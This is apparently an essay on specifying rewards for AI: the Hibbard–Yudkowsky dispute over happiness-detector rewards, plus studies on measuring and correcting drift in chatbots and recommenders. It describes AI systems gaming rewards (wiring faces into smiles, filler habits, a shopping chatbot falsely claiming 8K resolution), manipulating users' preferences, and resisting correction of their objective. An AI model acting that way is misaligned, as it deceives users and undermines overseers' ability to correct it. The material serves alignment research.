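Faulty measurement causes only some of these failures, so even a perfect happiness detector might not make a safe reward. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 to use such a detector to reward superintelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the result would be fatal. Their arguments mix three questions: whether a system can tell real happiness from fake, whether its reward depends on that knowledge, and whether happiness is all people want.

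### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard argued against controlling robots with laws, such as Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He preferred to give machines safe motives. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recogniser into more capable machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

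Yudkowsky's best-known critique quotes the proposal only up to this point. Hibbard also proposed that machines learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors use software to predict prices, and that these predictions count as rewards, along with predictions of health and wealth. He warned against reducing all this to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, the third person's death raises the average from 6 to 8.5. Hibbard wanted machines to follow the example of a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

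Hibbard later tried to turn this into rules. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he suggested counting people after death as maximally unhappy. Scoring the dead person as 0 lowers the average in the example to 5.7, so the machine has no reason to let him die. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he added that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. Taken literally, the two rules don't work together, because once anyone has died, the minimum stays at the score for the dead whatever the machine does. Hibbard saw a similar problem with living people whom nothing can console, and thought that a political process would have to settle such details.

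### Telling a smile from a smiley face

In May 2003, in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* on a mailing list about superintelligence, Hibbard drafted a law requiring any sufficiently powerful learning machine to have human happiness as its only initial reward. Experts in human behaviour would train its happiness recogniser. Yudkowsky answered that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. By 2006, in a draft book chapter, he had changed the example to molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

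The argument behind this image concerns learning from examples. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* illustrates it with a story that may not be true. US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

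A much smaller case shows why examples leave this freedom. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures with four pixels, and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After someone has labelled ten of the pictures, 64 ways of sorting still fit every label, and each of the other six pictures is a smile in exactly half of them. Since the labels alone don't determine how to classify any new picture, the result depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others.

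In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard argues that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on the dispute, describes this view as probably the majority opinion among laypeople. Hibbard had also complained, in the 2006 email thread *Two draft papers*, that Yudkowsky had no right to assume the machine would recognise expressions poorly, because a superintelligence would recognise them better than people do.

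Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that a machine can notice differences between things without sorting them the way people want. A smiley face differs from a human face, but two photographs of the same smiling woman also differ from each other. Which differences matter depends on the purpose. Someone sorting paintings might well count the Mona Lisa as smiling, even though the smile is only paint. Hibbard answered that people broadly agree about such categories, and that nearly everyone agrees about what a human is. He said a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do.

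Hibbard's answer is convincing for familiar cases. The counting argument applies equally to cats and cars, which people and machines both learn to recognise from limited examples, so it can't show that a learner will probably go wrong. Yudkowsky has a better case when the situation is new to everyone. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support led to a moral dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had faced that question. A superintelligence would create many such cases, and it would have no human consensus to copy until people had debated them and reached agreement.

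### When the reward ignores what the system knows

A machine that can distinguish dolls from people is safer only if its reward uses that distinction. In the 2001 plan, engineers freeze the recogniser while the rest of the machine keeps learning. The machine's model of the world might correctly represent a doll as plastic with no feelings, while the old recogniser still scores the doll's happiness at 0.95. The machine would choose its actions by the recogniser's score. Yudkowsky made this point in June 2006, saying that the AI is its code, so nobody gives it the code to look over and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

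Hibbard suggested averaging people's happiness so that the machine would gain nothing from a larger population. The machine could still raise the average by making dolls that score higher than people. If eight billion people score 0.70 on average, adding eight trillion dolls that score 0.95 raises the average to almost 0.95. His rule about the least happy people offers more protection, because extra dolls don't raise the lowest human score. But the machine could raise that score by altering the least happy person's face.

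An objective based on recognising happiness can still fail even if the recogniser makes no errors. Yudkowsky imagines one that accepts exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine pursuing those smiles is weak, it can get them only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Its trainers can't easily correct this behaviour in advance, because the machine can't do it while it is weak. According to an essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the good early behaviour would look like experimental proof that the method was sound.

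The argument assumes that the machine plans how to raise its score. If training had instead given it only a habit of helping people, it might keep helping them after it became powerful. But Hibbard's machines would plan, because they choose actions by predicting future happiness.

Having the machine predict future happiness does not by itself solve the problem. A wired smile is not evidence of a happy future, but the machine has to check its predictions against something. If it checks them against later readings from the recogniser, it learns to forecast readings, and a permanently wired face will produce high readings for life. Adding measures of health and wealth would make the reward harder to fake, but a machine could also alter bank balances, so each extra measure needs the same protection as the first.

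A better design would treat a smile as evidence of happiness, much as the taxi in the experiment by Cui and colleagues treated faces as evidence of what people wanted. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that a woman is happy. If it wires her face, she will smile whether she is happy or not:

P(smile | happy) = P(smile | unhappy) = 1

Bayes' rule then leaves the estimate at 60%, so the machine gains nothing by wiring her face. This works only if the machine takes its own interference into account and has a sound idea of what happiness is. Even then, the machine could still change the woman's feelings directly.

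### Letting people correct the definition

By 2004, Hibbard had revised his design so that the recogniser would keep changing instead of staying fixed, because technology might change human bodies and the ways people express happiness. One set of learning processes recognises humans and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reward it by agreeing with its judgements. Another set controls the machine's behaviour and is rewarded for happiness as the first set defines it.

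He asked Yudkowsky to criticise this version instead of the old one. Yudkowsky offered to mention it in a footnote, but saw no relevant difference. A machine can also manufacture signals of agreement, for example with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine mass-producing things that resemble programmers and approve of hydrogen atoms as examples of happiness. The machine uses hydrogen atoms because they are easy to make.

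The revision is a bigger improvement than Yudkowsky acknowledged. If the machine started to count dolls as happy people, real people could object and the definition would change. But they would have to notice while their objections still counted, and the machine determines who counts as human. If it classified enough dolls that agreed with it as human, their responses would help determine what else it classified as human.

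The outcome also depends on whether the machine judges its plans by today's definition or by the one that will apply in future, and Hibbard's short description does not specify which. Suppose its best plan scores 70 under today's definition, but it could persuade people to accept a looser one under which an easier plan would score 95. If it judges plans by the future definition, it will try to persuade them, just as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example converts Bob.

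If the machine judges plans by today's definition of happiness, it has a reason to resist any change to that definition, including an improvement. People could then correct the machine only if its reward gave it a reason to accept correction, and agreement about what happiness looks like doesn't provide one.

### Drugs, life satisfaction and the experience machine

A machine could also make people feel happy without making their lives better. In the 2003 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that an imaginary drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy Hibbard's recogniser. Hibbard replied that this confuses intelligence with a simple reflex. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that lasting happiness comes from things like family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that addiction leads to misery. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never considered drugging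 her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

He made this more precise in later papers, arguing that machines should give heavy weight to the distant future and aim for long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. That would rule out a drug that brings a few good weeks followed by years of addiction, but not one that worked for life. If the drug provided 10 points of satisfaction a year for 40 years and an ordinary good life provided 7, the totals would be 400 and 280, and looking further ahead would widen the gap.

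Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised a similar objection in June 2006, that a machine could find the brain's pleasure or satisfaction centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as life satisfaction, which they associate with an active life, love and good conversation. He asked why the machine would do something that Powell could see people would not want. Powell replied that he cared about what people say they want, while the machine would pursue only what made them happy.

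Hibbard's answer avoids the drug by having the detector measure both how people feel and whether others would recognise their lives as good. That may well be a better objective, but "happiness" now has to cover friendship, freedom, work and much else. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake a magical category, a simple word that a designer expects to supply everything they want from the system.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a harder case, an experience machine that would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

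| What the machine does | Would it satisfy a perfect detector of human smiles? | Would it satisfy a perfect detector of felt happiness? | Would people agree to it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes smiling dolls | No | No | Hardly anyone |
| Wires human faces into smiles | Yes | No | Hardly anyone |
| Keeps the brain's pleasure centres on | Perhaps | Yes | Probably few |
| Puts people in experience machines | Perhaps | Yes | Some |

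People's refusal isn't conclusive evidence about what is good for them. They may distrust the machine or prefer the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. A hedonist, who thinks that only felt happiness makes a life go well, can say that those who refuse are mistaken.

Hedonism is only one view of what makes a life go well. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* presents it alongside two others. One holds that a life goes well when a person's desires are fulfilled, and the other that several different goods, including social goods, make a life go well. Similarly, *Complexity of Value* argues that the items on the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people value for their own sake, such as truth, friendship and freedom, don't reduce to one another.

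A designer can see the problem with the reward without settling this dispute. Some people would choose an experience machine and others would refuse. A system rewarded only for felt happiness would have an incentive to put everyone in one, including those who had refused, because their objection would not lower its reward once they were inside and happy.

### What modern learned models change

Yudkowsky's doubts about learning from examples look weaker now than they did in 2008. In *Magical Categories* he mocked the hope that training a neural network on winning and losing games would produce a chess player. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength by training a network on games it played against itself, though it also searched ahead through possible moves.

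Language models have similarly made it easier to specify human values. Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least in writing. Engineers could ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as a score. Barnett claims that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had expected a usable measure of human values to be hard to write down, and that it was proving easier than they had thought. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

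Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never doubted a superintelligence would understand people. In his view, getting something into a system's predictions is much easier than getting it into its preferences. One sceptic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that rings a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program is short, but it gives a powerful system no reason to follow the advice. Another commenter objected that a language model built into the system, unlike a stranger on the telephone, would share the system's knowledge and could follow its reasoning.

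*Varieties of Doom* argues, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 account, that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they become superintelligent. If so, engineers can use that understanding while they can still change the system. Hibbard's early recogniser could then be far better than anything available in 2001, which would make the smiley faces much less likely. But a better recogniser would not by itself stop a machine from tampering with the readings or putting unwilling people in experience machines.

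An accurate judge can also fail once a system is trained to maximize its scores, as Echo-N1's reply-only judge did. The problem would be harder for a modern model judging whole lives, because the system being trained could choose which lives to show it and how to describe them.

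## Testing whether a system has drifted

A rising reward can mean that a system is serving people better or that it has drifted from what they would endorse. To tell which, developers need a second measure that isn't used in training and a group of users who keep the unoptimised version. Researchers have tried most parts of this test on social media feeds and chatbots, but rarely all together.

### A procedure in seven steps

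Suppose a company has begun to train a companion chatbot on heart reactions. It could check for drift as follows.

1. Write down what users are supposed to gain. The company might say that after a month they should feel less lonely and see their friends at least as often as before. If it decides this only after seeing the results, it can call whatever went up a success.
2. Choose a measure of endorsement that plays no part in training, such as whether users say a week later that they are glad they used the chatbot. Staff shouldn't use the answers to pick the best of dozens of versions either, because that would turn the survey into another target.
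3. Keep a randomly chosen group of people on the version without the new training. The company should survey everyone it assigned to each version, including those who have stopped using it. Otherwise, a version that drove unhappy users away would look better for having lost them.
4. Raise the weight on hearts in steps, and look for the point where hearts keep rising but endorsement doesn't.
5. Follow people for weeks. In the sycophancy experiments, people rated the advice before they could know how the quarrel would end.
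6. Break the results down by groups named in advance, especially people who are isolated, very young or in distress.
7. Tell a sample of users how the system works and ask whether they accept it.

For the follow-up, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They recommend repeating the same tests after every major update.

Invented figures show what the fourth step might find if the company tried four weights, one more than Meta did.

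| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Users glad a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 60% |
| 0.1 | +10% | 61% |
| 0.2 | +20% | 60% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 58% |

The last row looks best if you consider only hearts. With about 9,500 answers per row, the margin of error on the difference between two rows is about 1.4 percentage points. The company could therefore conclude that a weight of 0.3 is worse than none, but not that a weight of 0.1 helps. If it had tested only the first two weights, it would not have detected a problem.

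### How many answers the test needs

The number of answers needed in each group, or arm, depends on the size of the fall that the company wants to be able to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of glad users in the two arms, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 60% to 58%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or about 9,500 answers per arm. If only 5% of users answer the survey, the company needs about 190,000 users per arm.

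| Fall to detect | Answers per arm | Users per arm if 5% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 1,500 | 31,000 |
| 60% to 58% | 9,500 | 190,000 |
| 60% to 59% | 38,000 | 760,000 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many people. A big company can run a test of that size, but most academic researchers can't. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned a trial of personalised chatbots with 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If 60% of users are glad they used an app to begin with, that is a fall of roughly 15 percentage points. A trial of this size can miss a fall of two points, which would mean 200,000 fewer glad users in an app with ten million.

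Harm to a small group is even harder to find in an average. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the share of them who are glad falls from 60% to 30% while nobody else is affected. The overall share falls by 0.6 points, which takes about 105,000 answers per arm to detect. If the company can identify the vulnerable users, about 40 answers per arm from them would be enough. It has to choose the groups beforehand, because testing 20 unaffected groups gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

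### Comparing Twitter's two timelines

Twitter, which began ranking timelines by machine learning in 2016, has run a randomised experiment with an unoptimised group, whose timelines used the older format that shows the newest tweets first. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) puts the experiment's size at about two million users. The experiment measured which political content the ranking amplified. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the ranking favoured right-leaning news sources, but this result doesn't show whether users wanted the ranked tweets.

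Milli and colleagues asked users that question in February 2023. As outsiders, they had each person rate tweets from both timelines instead of assigning people to one or the other. A browser extension collected the ranked tweets while a screen hid them from the user, who then rated the tweets from both timelines in random order. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people couldn't produce the difference in ratings between the timelines. This helps explain how a fairly small study could detect users' slight overall preference for the ranked tweets.

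Only one of the researchers' five preregistered predictions failed. They had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its algorithms for retention and they assumed that people return to what makes them feel good. They correctly predicted that the ranked tweets would make readers feel worse about their political opponents, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations.

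Users disliked the ranked political tweets, which an overall score would have hidden. Testers should therefore break results down by type of content as well as by type of person.

A comparison at one moment can't show how months of ranking affect someone. Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking influences whom people follow, so it had partly shaped even the newest-first timeline. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in general (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in a national survey) and more often Democrats.

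### What happens over days and weeks

The effects of a chatbot may build up with use, so researchers have to assign different people to different versions and check on them later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK residents talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

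That difference does not prove that the advice was valuable, though a company could easily take it that way. The advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ in well-being. When the researchers asked people whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers.

These results show influence without added benefit, but they don't show harm. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. People whose chatbot knew their personal details followed its advice slightly more often and had slightly better well-being at follow-up than those who got impersonal advice. Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and only once, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none or what daily advice would do.

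The choice of control group can change the conclusion. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among students. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, as expected when students get to know each other, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the control group, the developers might have credited the app with the whole fall. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They found that how close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. They could tell this only because one group had a chatbot that remembered nothing.

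Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

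Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. But people in the ChatGPT trial chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. The researchers did assign the voices at random. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those using text, yet after adjusting for time they were slightly less lonely and less dependent, although these advantages faded with heavy use. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of harm or benefit.

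In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 296 first-semester students either texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

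When the trial ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. Ranking the activities by continued use would therefore have correctly put texting a person first, but it would also have put the chatbot above the journal, though the two had done equally well against loneliness. A company that judged its chatbot by mood or return visits would have overestimated the chatbot's benefit.

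The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The UBC researchers add that students have many people around them, and that a chatbot might help an isolated person more, such as someone elderly.

### Raising the dose in steps

The four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* comes closest to the fourth step. The researchers made five versions of one AI model, ranging from strongly avoiding a relationship with the user to strongly seeking one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A one-day A/B test would therefore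 have overstated the lasting difference in appeal, measuring a gap almost three times as large.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength, so comparing only the two extreme versions would have missed the one with the largest effects. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more per conversation, so a system rewarded for mood would have favoured them. After a month, their effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A small trial would have given much weaker evidence that there was no average benefit.

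Averages hid differences between people. The researchers used sadness at the end of each week's conversations as a sign of wanting the AI. In 23% of participants, this sadness grew while their enjoyment fell. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is a warning sign of dependence but isn't enough to diagnose it.

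Choosing which groups to examine is still partly guesswork. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who had already used companion apps, and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that effects vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

Ratings from real users give a less controlled but much larger test. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used software to classify a sample of 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It looked for those that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgements for them or leading them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

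The researchers then examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained directly on these ratings could therefore be rewarding disempowerment.

When the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values, but above average if they had adopted a false belief. Some users in the first group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". People can mark a chatbot down only for harm they have noticed, and a survey a week later would have the same weakness. Testers therefore also need to check users' beliefs against the facts.

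These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Some people may also rightly value a direct verdict on a difficult relationship. Sharma and colleagues found a weaker problem in one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowerment, the rate of disempowering replies barely changed.

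### Weaknesses of asking people

A survey can show a change in the wrong direction if a new version affects who answers. Suppose 60% of users are glad they used the old version and 58% are glad they used the new one. If glad users answer 6% of the time and the others 4%, the survey gives 69.2% and 67.4%. Both figures are too high, but the gap is about right. Now suppose the new version makes its dissatisfied users less willing to answer, so only 3.5% of them do. The new version then scores 70.3%, which looks like an improvement over the old one.

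The overall response rate in this example falls from 5.2% to 4.95%, a difference that a test with 190,000 users per arm would detect. Testers should therefore compare response rates before answers. They could also recruit a research panel. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants until the follow-up, and at that rate 10,000 people per arm would provide the 9,500 answers. But panel members have agreed to take part in research, whereas the defenders argue for user signals mainly because these come from people who chose the product for their own purposes.

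People also adapt, so someone who has slept an hour less each night for months may think of tiredness as normal and report no problem. Adaptation can also hide benefits, because people stop noticing improvements they have had for a while. Asking about things people can count, such as hours slept or friends seen, reduces this problem, and the control group shows what those numbers would otherwise have been.

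Rationalising after the fact is harder to separate from real benefit. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large among those who had only discussed hobbies. Following advice may help people, or motivated people may both follow advice and feel better. People may also want to justify the effort they made. Comparing everyone by the version they received, whether or not they followed the advice, removes the differences in motivation, but bias remains if one version persuades more people to make an effort that they then want to justify.

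The most serious difficulty is that a system can change people's standards, as happened to Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example. In *Neural steering vectors*, participants who spent a month with relationship-seeking AI scored 5.8 points higher on wanting future AI companionship than those who spent it with relationship-avoiding AI. A single session had no clear effect a month later.

As a partial check, testers could describe a typical month with each version, including time spent, mood and contact with friends, to people in both arms and ask which they would choose. If both arms choose the same version, the result is fairly secure. If each arm prefers its own, the survey can't show which version is better, and the company has to judge them by the aims it wrote down at the start. A chatbot meant to leave friendships intact has failed if people see their friends less, even if they no longer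 mind.

The last step, telling users how the system works, can also distort the result. As Denisova and Cairns found with games, people may enjoy a system more just because they know it adapts to them. The company should therefore collect ordinary ratings first and explain afterwards. Similarly, when their trial ended, Akbulut and colleagues told participants which version each had used and why, and offered to delete their data permanently. A company could also let users switch to the unoptimised version and count how many do, since switching takes a little more commitment than ticking a box. The wording of the explanation still matters. Users would probably answer differently if told "we train it on replies that people love" than if told "we train it to make you press the heart", though both describe the same system.

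## Correcting the objective

Once developers detect drift in a test, they have to decide what to change. The easiest remedies keep the same reward but optimise it less strongly. Others replace the measurement, penalise changes in the user, stop maximising the feeling, or let the user make part of the decision.

### Pursuing the same reward less hard

At Meta, Han and colleagues contained the needless farewells mainly by giving hearts a smaller weight. They say such "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they can optimise for hearts. Trying several weights is simple, but a smaller weight reduces the signal's benefit as well as its harm.

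Developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting probability of a reply and π the new one, training maximises the average of

r − λ ln(π / π₀)

where r is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model says goodbye in one reply out of 100, and the reward model scores a goodbye 3 points above anything else. With λ at 1, ideal training raises the share of goodbyes to 17%. With λ at 3, it reaches only 2.7%. The penalty limits the effect of errors in the estimate, except rare and enormous ones. It slows good changes just as much, because it contains no information about which changes users would endorse.

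A conditional reward is more selective. Han and colleagues proposed counting hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, and RedNote's search assistant uses a similar rule. This prevents a useless reply from being rewarded for its popularity, provided it scores poorly on the other measure.

A more recent method adds standards while training is under way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model on two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. The counselling reward came from a model of clinical psychologists' preferences. Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 sample replies and their scores, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could write one new penalty. A third model then checked every new reply against the list:

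reward = score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits

The software dropped a penalty once the sampled replies no longer triggered it. The researchers judged the results on benchmarks that were not used in the reward.

| Benchmark score | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best during training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, at the end | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best during training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
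| Stories, at the end | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Retraining the reward model on the bad habits did not prevent reward hacking, so the penalties had to keep changing along with the model.

Even with penalties, the final scores were a little below the best ones. Stopping early would have given much of the same benefit, since the best counselling model trained without penalties scored 3.69, against 3.80 for the final model trained with them. But a developer needs the outside benchmark to know when to stop. The penalties also require judging every reply, and they depend on what the second model labels a fault. Baldo and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate chatbots' replies, even with a shared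 scoring guide. The benchmark also didn't measure whether any patient got better.

### Rewarding what people say afterwards

If people watch things they don't want to watch, optimizing less strongly for watch time won't reveal what they would prefer. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google added survey answers to the reward of a large commercial recommendation system. Across more than two million interactions that users had rated from one to five, people who finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings.

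Only about one interaction in thousands came with a survey answer, so the researchers trained a network to predict the probability, p, that a user would give an item four or five stars. They then set the item's reward to engagement multiplied by p if p was above 0.75, and to zero otherwise.

Suppose a user watches one video for ten minutes with p at 0.7, and another for four minutes with p at 0.9. Multiplying minutes by p gives rewards of 7 and 3.6, so the longer, less satisfying video still earns more. With the threshold, the rewards are 0 and 3.6. In live tests, both methods reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the threshold significantly increased satisfying engagement.

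| Result after more than a month of live testing | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One-star and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

The two engagement figures rely partly on predictions from a separate satisfaction model, but the survey answers and dismissals moved the same way. The effects are small, though the new reward trained only one of several programs that suggested items to a final ranking stage. The results are good evidence that a company can put stated satisfaction into a working reward. The new reward doesn't fully solve the problem of engagement, because the system still favors the longer of two equally satisfying items. A survey about a recent video also can't measure regret that comes later.

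In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed when customers rate a shopping chatbot. The customers were simulated and couldn't see the products' features for themselves. When they rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised the ratings while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. In the delayed version, another language model simulated the purchase and its outcome before the customer gave a rating.

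The researchers then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirements. The value of each outcome was 0 if the person bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought was unsuitable, and the lowest available price divided by the price paid if it was suitable.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
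|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have rated the two chatbots equally. Simulating outcomes removes the incentive to raise false hopes, even if some of them are wrong, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by describing the product more optimistically.

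Simulating whether a woman will be glad in a year that she left her husband is much harder than simulating whether a buyer will find that a television has 8K resolution, and Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need other methods. Hindsight also wouldn't protect someone like Bob, the man converted to conspiracy theories, because he would judge the outcome after the system had changed his beliefs.

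Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to reward later outcomes, each requiring more resources than the last. First, a developer can score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Second, it can train a model to predict a conversation's later outcome from part of the conversation. Third, it can follow up with users and compare whole conversations by the regret or clarity they led to. Their example is a user who asks every week whether a date who has stopped replying is still interested. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but the repeated reassurance can postpone an honest look at the relationship. Only the third method observes this effect directly, and developers need its data to show that the first two work.

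### Penalising influence on the user

Better measurement doesn't stop a system from making its users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove that incentive. They trained a model on past choices to predict how people's tastes would change under a new recommender. The recommender's reward then scored each chosen item three times and added the results:

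reward = value by current tastes + value by starting tastes + value by "natural" tastes

Natural tastes are those the user would have developed without the system's influence. Suppose an item is worth 8 under his current tastes, which the system has shaped, −2 under the tastes he had before, and 0 under his natural tastes. Its total is 6. An item worth 5, 5 and 4 totals 14 and ranks higher, although he now likes it less than the first.

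The researchers tested this on simulated users who could develop different tastes, some easier to serve than others. An ordinary recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards one of the tastes that were easier to serve.

| Total value of the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |

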